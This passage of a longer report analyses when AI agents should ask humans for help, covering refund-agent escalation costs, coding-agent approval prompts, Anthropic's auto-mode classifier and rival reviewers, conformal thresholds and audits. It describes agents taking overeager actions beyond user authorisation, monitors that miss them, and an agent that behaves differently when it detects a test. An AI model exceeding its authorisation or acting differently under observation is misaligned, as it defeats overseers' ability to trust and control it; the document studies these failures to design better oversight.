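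Compulsory handovers also use up employees' time. Suppose the law covered the refund shop, whose employees can answer 150 of every 1,000 requests. If 50 customers from group D ask for a person, employees will answer them instead of 50 customers the agent would have escalated from group B. Help matters in about 10 of every 50 requests in group B but in only one of every 100 in group D, so the shop would miss nine or ten more needed escalations, costing it about $950. Paying employees to answer another 50 requests instead would cost $200.

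## Approval prompts and questions in coding agents

A coding agent that needs permission for each risky step may ask dozens of times in a single task, whereas a customer service agent usually hands over a conversation only once. Before August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before it ran most commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked before 15.8% of its tool calls in one week, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. At those rates, a task with 200 tool calls would produce about 32 prompts and one refusal.

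Approval prompts can be useful even when users accept nearly all of them. If users were right to refuse the 7% of Claude Code's requests that they turned down, asking would be worthwhile whenever an unwanted action is more than about 14 times as bad as having to answer a prompt. But people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless, as in the experiment with paid testers described earlier. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

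Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole gap, because a plan also gives people more to disagree with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully also check the actions it asks to take.

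Many users turn approval prompts off, so an agent that asks about every action can end up running without any approval checks. By June 2026, half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt disabled. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started this way.

### Rules first, a person last

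In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check. Anthropic describes several layers:

1. **Rules** let harmless actions through, such as reading and searching files. Edits inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
2. **A fast classifier** checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
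3. **A slower check** follows only if the fast one objects. The same model reasons about the action before it decides.
4. **Feedback** goes to the agent after a block. It receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. **A person** comes in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

For example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete them from the shared server. The classifier should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent can then delete those copies or ask the user which ones they meant.

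The classifier acts as the first helper and the user as the second. In the refund example, the larger model passed a case to an employee when it was uncertain. But auto mode involves the user mainly after the classifier has repeatedly refused actions, so nobody reviews an action that it wrongly allows.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

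| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the fast stage has flagged. It removes most needless blocks but also releases some dangerous actions.

The 17% is a rough estimate. If it means nine of the 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. No whole number of 52 cases gives 6.6%, so the rates may be averages over repeated runs. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also find harder to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast stage, which could make the 6.6% look better than it is.

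In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

### How many needless blocks one miss is worth

Whether the slower stage is worth having depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses dangerous actions at the same rate as it missed the 52 overeager ones.

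| Per 1,000 actions | Needless blocks | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 1 |
| Both stages | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| Fast stage alone | 84.9 | 0.066 |

Adding the slower stage avoids 80.9 needless blocks but lets through another 0.104 dangerous actions. The full pipeline is therefore better than the fast stage alone only if missing one dangerous action is less bad than about 780 needless blocks (80.9 / 0.104). It is better than no check at all if missing one dangerous action is worse than about five needless blocks.

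The upper limit depends heavily on both inputs. It falls to about 77 if one action in 100 is dangerous, and rises to about 7,800 if one in 10,000 is. If the full pipeline really misses 30% of dangerous actions and the fast stage still misses 6.6%, the limit is about 350.

The cost of a needless block depends on what happens next. If each one interrupted a developer at a cost of $1, the limit would be a loss of $780 per miss. But in auto mode, a needless block usually just makes the agent retry. If a retry costs two cents, the limit is under $16, and deleting a production database costs far more than that. Giving the agent feedback therefore strengthens the case for a stricter check, because it makes needless blocks cheaper.

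A stricter check would bring the prompts back, though. With the fast stage alone, an agent that did nothing wrong would be blocked 20 times in about 235 actions, on average, and have to stop for its user. With both stages, that would take about 5,000 actions. A developer could use the fast stage alone for commands that touch production data and both stages for the rest.

### Later tests of auto mode

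In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans. It based the decision partly on the experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They refused 143 of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so adding a reviewer like them after auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the terms used earlier, the value of help in those 116 cases was 5%. A developer who read each command closely might have caught many more.

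Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. Overeager actions are harder to judge, so this figure does not replace the 17% for those actions. Anthropic did not publish a new rate of needless blocks with these results, so nobody outside the company can update the trade-off above.

Anthropic also compared real sessions, but only those its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

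*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks designed to lead an agent into harm. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approver and 14.8% with auto mode, a reduction of about a quarter. Neither the agent nor the classifier used an Anthropic model, and the two conditions used different software around the agent, so the result is weak evidence about the product Anthropic sells. It does suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the models and the tasks.

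People still make some decisions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that, by default, no mode automatically approves commands that delete critical directories, or any tool the user has marked "ask". Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Similar checks from OpenAI, Cursor and Amazon

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project and run local commands. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 720 needed review, and each of these would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found another way to continue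 in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Cursor's Auto-review also uses a small model to check actions in context. To build a test set, Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, reduced about 12 hours of the company's coding sessions to 6,122 labelled rows. They added artificial cases because the worst actions are rare in ordinary work. They also ran cases repeatedly, and if the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were too vague. They had to redo the labels each time they changed the categories of forbidden behaviour.

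Kiro's reviewer, released in November 2026, has a third option besides allowing and blocking, which is to ask the user when it isn't sure.

| | When a person comes in | Reported results | Published miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 0.4% of benign actions blocked | 17% of 52 real overeager actions |
| Codex | When Codex finds no safer way, or after repeated denials | About 1% of reviewed actions denied | 9.7% of artificial overeager actions |
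| Cursor | After some blocks | About 4% of reviewed actions blocked, about 7% of chats interrupted | None |
| Kiro | When the reviewer is unsure, or after 3 steps in a row with a block | Under 1% of reviewed actions blocked, about 2% sent to the user | None |

These figures don't show which system is best. A block rate counts both justified and needless blocks, so it isn't an error rate. If one in 1,000 actions Cursor reviews were dangerous, at least 39 of every 40 blocks would be needless. The true share of needless blocks could be lower, because rules and sandboxes have already removed many of the safe actions. The interruption rates also have different denominators. Kiro reviews about 30% of actions and sends 2% of those to the user, or about 60 in every 10,000 actions, compared with three for Codex. Cursor counts chats, and a long chat has more chances for an interruption.

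Kiro's design comes closest to the threshold rules described earlier, because it sends uncertain actions to the user. Amazon could check whether the reviewer picks the right actions by measuring how often users refuse them. If users still approved 97% of them, the reviewer would be little better than the old prompts at selecting which actions to send.

Codex can also collect a useful label when a user overrides its reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a user can select a denied action and approve it for one retry, which the reviewer then checks again. Each override identifies a block that may have been unnecessary. There is no matching record when the reviewer approves a dangerous action, so tuning the reviewer on overrides alone would make it steadily more permissive, the same mistake as training the refund agent only on employees' complaints.

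### An agent that learns from approvals

The research system Hedwig (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) learns when to ask from each developer's own approvals and refusals. It scores each proposed action with a logistic regression on 13 features, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. It updates the regression after every decision and keeps separate weights for each project. Fixed rules, such as a ban on editing certain files, apply first. Hedwig then approves high-scoring actions silently, approves those in the middle but lists them for later inspection, and asks about the rest.

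Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written rules. A language model judged which operations needed a check-in.

| | Check-ins for the cautious developer | Needed check-ins made | Check-ins for the permissive developer, who needed none |
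|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig made two more needed check-ins and two more needless ones, so it did better if missing a needed check-in is worse than making a needless one. For the permissive developer, it only added interruptions. Eleven operations and two imaginary developers are far too few to show that the method works in general.

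The larger difficulty is that a high approval rate may not mean a developer wants fewer check-ins. Hedwig infers that it does when the developer has approved at least 90% of requests. Claude Code's users approve 93% to 97% on average, so the typical user would meet that threshold even without reading the requests. Salerno and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams flag long runs of approvals by one reviewer for a second look. A system like Hedwig could similarly give such approvals less weight, and give more to plans that the developer has edited or rejected.

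### When a coding agent stops to ask a question

A classifier can decide whether to approve an action in the user's place, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as whether the shop wants coupons to combine with loyalty discounts. No permission mode in Claude Code automatically approves the built-in tool for asking the user questions.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Blockchain News reports that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, and Anthropic notes that part of this increase may come from users adjusting the settings to their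 preferences. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, probably because they watched it work instead of approving each action.

A well-calibrated agent would ask more questions on harder tasks, but so could an agent that asks at the wrong times. Suppose an agent asks a question in 15 of 100 easy tasks and 30 of 100 hard ones, and an answer would matter in 40 of the hard tasks. If it picks the 30 hard tasks at random, about 12 of those questions are useful, and it misses 28 tasks where it should have asked. If it picks well, all 30 are useful and it misses only 10. The rate of asking is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know what the agent would have done without each answer and check some of the tasks in which it asked nothing.

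The agent's reason for stopping doesn't show whether its question was needed either. When an agent offers two approaches, it may already favour the right one. Comparing the user's answer with the agent's preference is an unreliable test, because the preference can influence the answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, who 86% of the time chose the option that the agent had been assigned to favour. With two options and no influence, the figure would have been about 50%. A user who agrees with the agent may therefore have had a different answer before reading its recommendation, and a system that counted every agreement as an unneeded question would learn to ask too rarely. An agent could get more reliable labels by recording its preference privately and presenting the options neutrally in a random share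 of its questions.

### How far instructions can change the threshold

Developers can also tell a coding agent to ask more. In the HiL-Dynamics tests of May 2026, Trinh and colleagues ran commercial coding agents on tasks from HiL-Bench, all of which lack information that only a person can supply. The agents rarely used their built-in tools for asking questions. The researchers then added a second question tool and detailed instructions about when and how to ask. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7% to 53% for Codex, running GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. Because the researchers added the tool and the instructions together, the gains can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

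The two agents also responded to different wording. Codex went from 0.5 questions per task to 4.7 when the instructions said that it must ask and would otherwise fail. The same wording added only 0.9 questions per task for Claude Code, which improved more when the researchers stopped it from treating patterns in the existing code as a reason not to ask. A team that switches from one agent to the other therefore can't assume that identical instructions will produce the same threshold for asking.

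Both agents still solved far fewer tasks than the 80% to 90% that agents typically solve with full information. The tests also leave out the cost of asking too much. On a fully specified task, 4.7 questions at $4 each would waste almost $19 of a developer's time. An agent told not to infer anything from the code might ask how discounts combine even when the project's tests already contain the answer.

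## Checking that a threshold holds when conditions change

A shop sets its threshold using past cases, then applies it to new ones. By then, the customers, the agent's language model or the employees who answer the agent's requests may have changed. The right response to such a distribution shift depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example at the shop | What the shop needs to do |
|---|---|---|
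| Costs | A request starts costing $8 of an employee's time instead of $4 | Recalculate the threshold, here from 4% to 8% |
| Base rate of errors | Fraudsters send more of the same false claims as before | Correct the scores for the new rate |
| Mix of cases | Foreign orders grow from a tenth of requests to a third | Recalibrate foreign and domestic orders separately |
| The agent's model | The provider releases a new version | Collect new labels and recalibrate |
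| Helpers | Experienced employees leave | Collect decisions from the current employees |

A threshold still holds when the mix of cases changes if the scores are already right for each kind of case. For example, if help matters in 20% of the foreign orders that score 0.2, the threshold still works when foreign orders become more common, although the agent will ask more often.

Recalibration can't repair a poor ranking. If a new model is equally confident in its right and wrong decisions, its recalibrated scores will all be close to its average accuracy. The agent will then ask about nearly every case or hardly any.

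### When errors become more common

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs $40 and a request for help costs $4, so the agent should ask when its risk of error is above 10%. The agent's overall error rate then rises from 10% to 30%, but the system still estimates the risk of each decision the same way. A refund request with an estimated risk of 5% is below the threshold, so the agent decides it alone.

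To correct the score, the shop can use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (odds of an error now / odds of an error before).

A 5% risk has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The overall odds of an error have risen from 0.1/0.9 to 0.3/0.7, a factor of 3.86. Multiplying 0.053 by this factor gives new odds of 0.203 for this request, a risk of about 17%. Acting alone now has an expected cost of $6.75, so the agent should ask. The shop can correct every score this way or lower the threshold on the old scores from 10% to 2.8%.

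The formula assumes that errors look the same as before and have only become more common. That is reasonable when familiar kinds of fraud increase, but not when a new returns policy makes the agent wrong about requests it used to handle correctly.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests this correction on a system that watches coding agents and predicts whether they will succeed. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it to a tenth, holding out each of the ten in turn. The predictor stopped a run once its confidence in an outcome reached 95%. When GPT-5-mini was held out, the predictor's confidence averaged 97% across 235 predicted successes, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Correcting for GPT-5-mini's own success rate narrowed this gap only from 19 percentage points to 14, so something besides the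 base rate must have changed.

Most of the agents did not cause this problem. When one predictor judged two unfamiliar agents, its corrected errors for the two typically differed by only 2 to 4 points. A team could therefore reuse a threshold successfully for several agents and then have it fail badly for the next one.

### Conformal prediction and a robot that asks

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots in a method called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the robot discards those below the threshold. If exactly one option remains,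 the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

To keep the failure rate at or below ε, the basic method sets the cutoff from N past cases with known answers:

1. Record the probability that the model gave to the correct option in each case.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest.
3. Find the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, and use it as the cutoff.
4. In a new case, keep every option that has at least this probability.

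Suppose the shop has 19 past cases and wants a failure rate of at most 10%. It sets the threshold at the 18th highest probability, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose that probability is 20%. If the agent gives "pay" 55%, "refuse" 30% and "store credit" 15%, then "pay" and "refuse" remain and the agent asks. If it gives them 85%, 10% and 5%, only "pay" remains and the agent pays.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 19 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. If the new case takes one of the first 18 places, which happens 90% of the time, its correct option stays within the cutoff. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its 85% target, but it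 asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 cases, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. In a real kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time with help and 62% without. For tasks with several steps, the method uses the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always choose correctly when the robot asks. It also applies to the overall success rate, which includes cases where a person chose. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of cases and failed to reach a correct plan in 13% of all cases. If all the failures happened when it acted alone, 39% of its plans in those cases were wrong.

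### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of loss. For an agent, the loss could be 1 when it acts alone and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. In the original form of the method, the developer chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(errors + 1) / (past cases + 1) ≤ target.

For a target of 2%, the agent is allowed to have acted alone and been wrong in at most 19 of 999 past cases. If the past and new cases are exchangeable, the expected share of such errors among new cases is then at most 2%.

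This target still counts errors as a share of all cases. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a stricter target, which limits the error rate among the cases a model handles alone. For each candidate threshold, they count those cases and the errors in them, then calculate the highest true error rate that is plausible at 95% confidence. They choose the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is below the target. To meet a 10% target, a developer needs at least 29 cases handled alone with no errors, or 46 with one.

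Even without a shift, the model Qwen3-4B exceeded a 10% error limit in 11% of trials, although the method is supposed to keep this to 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calibration cases. Another likely reason is that they tried 100 thresholds, so one could pass by luck. A developer can avoid this problem by testing thresholds from strictest to most permissive and stopping at the first failure, a procedure called Learn-then-Test.

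### How shift breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from the old ones. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on science questions split evenly among easy, medium and hard, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate averaged 9.9%, just within the 10% limit, but exceeded the limit in 47% of trials.

With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, none of the 500 trials exceeded the limit. But separate thresholds also make a model answer fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared a more elaborate version of grouping with a single threshold strict enough to answer equally few questions. The two protected the worst-off group about equally well, so most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions, although the grouped method finds the right amount of caution automatically.

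Changing the agent's instructions can raise its error rate more than changing the questions. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate on the questions it answered rose from 7% to 20%. Recalibrating the threshold brought the error rate back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. Rewording the prompt more formally made almost no difference. A team can't easily predict which prompt changes will matter, so it should recheck the threshold after each one.

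### Weighted and adaptive thresholds

If the shop knows how the mix has changed, it can reweight its old cases to match. When hard cases grow from a third of requests to half, each old hard case should count as 1.5 cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain that such weighting requires the relation between a case's features and its outcome to stay the same, and the weights to be known or estimated very accurately. Weighting also can't represent a kind of case that is missing from the old data.

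*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) calculates weights from the similarity between old and new prompts. This brought the guarantee closer to its target on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. New labels may help more than weights. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B from one set of questions to another, it answered 29% of the new questions with the old threshold and 38% with a weighted one. It answered 28% with a threshold based on 50 new labelled questions and 70% with one based on 500.

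Gibbs and Candès instead adjust the method's error level as outcomes arrive. If α is the target error rate and α_t is the level in use at step t, the update is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − error),

where "error" is 1 if the set of remaining options missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t keeps more options, so an agent that used this rule would ask more often. With a 10% target, one error cancels nine successes, as in the electricity company's forecasts described earlier.

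With γ = 0.005, the error rate after T cases is within 181/T of that target, however conditions change. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate. A fixed level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept its error rate near 10% over two-year periods. But the method needs the right answer after every case, which a shop doesn't have. Its guarantee, like the one for SOS (the algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues), covers only the average over the whole run.

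*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. It notes that an earlier short-period result relied on assumptions that rarely hold in practice, such as knowing the size of the shift in advance.

Controlling the long-run average too tightly can make an agent less reliable from one moment to the next. An agent with a true error rate of 10% will make about 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, typically give or take 30 by chance. An algorithm that has to keep the total much closer to 1,000 must offset this chance variation, so it becomes too cautious after an unlucky run and too lax after a lucky one, even if nothing about the cases has changed.

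Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this is unavoidable when the average's permitted deviation shrinks faster than 1/√T. With looser limits, the cost grows no faster than the cost of learning the threshold. They use ordinary conformal prediction and intervene only when the average is about to leave its permitted range. A shop should likewise tolerate ordinary chance variation in its missed-escalation rate instead of correcting for every error.

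### Experiments on abstention in unfamiliar conditions

Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this problem in 2020 with question-answering systems. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), they found that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question, and they trained a second model to predict the first one's errors. The second model did better when its training included some questions from outside the original domain.

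More recent experiments show that the benefit of abstaining depends on how far conditions have changed. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), language models had to find names in financial text. On familiar text, 34% of sentences contained an error, but the error rate was below 2% among the 40% with the highest confidence. On somewhat different text, abstaining on most sentences reduced the error rate from 59% to between 15% and 25%. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence signal could be used to identify a usefully large group of correct ones.

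In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list, as a system for routing support tickets does. They set thresholds to keep the error rate among answered cases at or below 10%, then changed the subject matter, how often each option was the right answer, or the list of options. They tested each method under nine changed conditions with three versions of each model, for 27 tests per model.

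| Method | Tests over 10%, Qwen3-0.6B | Cases answered, Qwen3-0.6B | Tests over 10%, Qwen3-4B | Cases answered, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Conformal prediction | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Learned risk score | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Learned score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 | 35% | 2 | 52% |

The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the top two. This probably helped because a 60% probability means something different with 77 options than with two. For the last row, the researchers set one threshold on familiar data and another on two different tasks, then used the stricter one. They noticed this rule's advantage only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. Conformal prediction did poorly partly because it doesn't control the error rate among answered cases.

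No threshold can compensate for a model whose confidence doesn't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Even among the 5% of decisions where its confidence was highest, Qwen3-0.6B was wrong 30% to 60% of the time on banking questions with 77 possible categories and on financial tweets. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, leaving only wrong answers, the learned score led this model to abstain in only 36% of cases and the larger model in 17%.

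Some signals do transfer to new conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that a single calibrator for agents had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared on GAIA, a benchmark not used in its training. That error may still be too high for a reliable threshold, so a shop would have to check the calibrator on its own cases.

### Testing a threshold before using it

A common test splits past cases in half at random, sets the threshold on one half and checks it on the other. In such a test in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model's abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of its target on average. But a random split makes the two halves alike, so the test doesn't show whether the threshold will hold when conditions change. The shop should instead set the threshold on data from January to September and test it on October to December. It should also set the threshold without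 any foreign orders and test it on those orders, then do the same with electronics.

The shop needs to report unneeded and missed escalations separately for each group of customers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which systems using a single confidence threshold accepted requests in English more often than requests in other languages. The systems still answered a larger share of the English requests when each language had its own threshold, set to give the same error rate.

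Evaluators should also break results down by stakes. Suppose help would matter for 950 small refunds and 50 large ones, and the agent fails to ask for it on 38 of the small ones and 20 of the large ones. Its missed-escalation rate is only 5.8%. But if a miss costs $40 on a small refund and $800 on a large one, the 20 misses on large refunds account for 91% of the loss.

Next, the shop can record what the agent would have done under the new threshold while the old one still controls its actions. Suppose the shop, in the earlier example of four groups of refund requests, considers raising the threshold on the value of help from 0.04 to 0.10. The agent would stop asking about the 200 requests in group C, but employees still answer them during the trial. They find that help matters in 10 of them, so the change would save $800 in employees' time but cause errors costing $1,000.

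A silent trial of a lower threshold provides less information, because nobody has helped with the extra cases in which the agent would ask. The shop has to send a random sample of those cases to employees. A silent trial also can't show how people would respond to the change. Employees might read requests more carefully if they received fewer. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same difficulty with groups of machines, where an update that changes how they act can also change the distribution of future scores. The shop should therefore introduce the new threshold for a small, random share of customers first.

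Finally, the shop has to repeat these tests whenever the agent's model changes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that even closely related models can differ greatly in how readily they escalate. If the provider allows it, the shop should keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

### How many cases to audit

After the change, the shop needs to audit a random sample of the work the agent did without asking. The table shows what an audit can establish at 95% confidence. A miss is a case where help would have mattered.

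| Cases audited | Misses found | True share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | Below 1.0% |
| 500 | 0 | Below 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.3% to 3.1% |

When an audit finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases audited. At $4 a case, auditing 300 cases costs $1,200, but checking each of ten customer groups to the same standard costs $12,000. If auditors notice only half of the misses, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the rate is below about 2%, rather than 1%.

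An agent can meet a 1% limit on missed escalations among the requests it handles alone and still miss a much larger share of all needed escalations. In the first example of 1,000 refund requests, the agent handled 880 alone and made 80 needed escalations. If 1% of those 880 also needed escalation, it would have missed about 9 of 89, or 10%.

Detecting a small rise in misses takes far more cases than setting a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the shop would need to audit about 3,800 cases before the change and 3,800 after it.

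### Monitoring without too many false alarms

A shop that runs a new statistical test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking the same growing sample every day also produces too many false alarms. A sequential test avoids this problem by keeping a running total that the shop can check as often as it likes.

Suppose the shop can accept misses in up to 1% of solo cases and wants to detect a rise to 3%. It starts with a total of 1 and updates it after each randomly chosen audit:

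- If the auditor finds a miss, multiply the total by 0.03/0.01 = 3.
- If not, multiply it by 0.97/0.99 = 0.98.

The shop raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. While the true rate is 1% or less, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the audits continue. If the true rate is 3% from the start, the alarm comes after about 270 audits on average, and at 5%, after about 100. But a long period with a low rate can push the total close to zero and delay the alarm when conditions later worsen. The shop should start a new test after each planned change and allow for the false-alarm risk that each new test adds.

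Some signs that conditions have changed can be detected without audits. Saeed and colleagues compared the categories a model chose in its last 50 cases with their usual frequencies. This detected 95% to 99% of the changes in frequency that monitors of confidence and text had missed. These changes hadn't made the models less accurate, though, so an alarm is a reason to audit more cases, not proof that the threshold has failed. A threshold that fails without an alarm is more dangerous. When the researchers changed only the list of options, their measure of unfamiliar text flagged none of the cases. Similarly, a shop that monitors only customers' messages could miss the effects of a new returns policy, because the messages may look the same as before.

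### Whether an agent behaves differently when audited

An agent might ask for help more often when it can tell that someone is testing it. Artificial customer names, unusually tidy records or a notice that a reviewer will check the work could all reveal a test. If training rewarded questions in test-like situations, the agent could have learned this behavior without any intention to deceive.

To prevent this, the shop can choose cases for audit at random from ordinary work after the agent has finished. If nothing reveals the choice in advance, the agent can't treat the selected cases differently, so the audit results are an unbiased sample of its ordinary work. For random checks before an action, the system should record the agent's plan before deciding whether to send the case to an employee. Auditors should also work from the logs of the agent's tools, since the agent's summary may leave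 out a mistake.

The shop can measure the effect of visible oversight by telling the agent, in a random half of 2,000 cases, that an employee will review its work. If the agent asks for help in 18% of those cases and 12% of the others, the notice has raised its rate of asking by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 9. Tests where the agent knows about the review would then overstate how often it asks in ordinary work. The experiment wouldn't show why the agent responds to the notice, or whether the extra requests are useful.

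Unannounced audits have limits too. An agent that has learned that any case may be audited could behave well throughout, and its record wouldn't show what it would do if the audits stopped. Audits also can't show how the agent would act in situations that haven't come up yet, and they will usually miss very rare ones, such as a chance to delete customer records.
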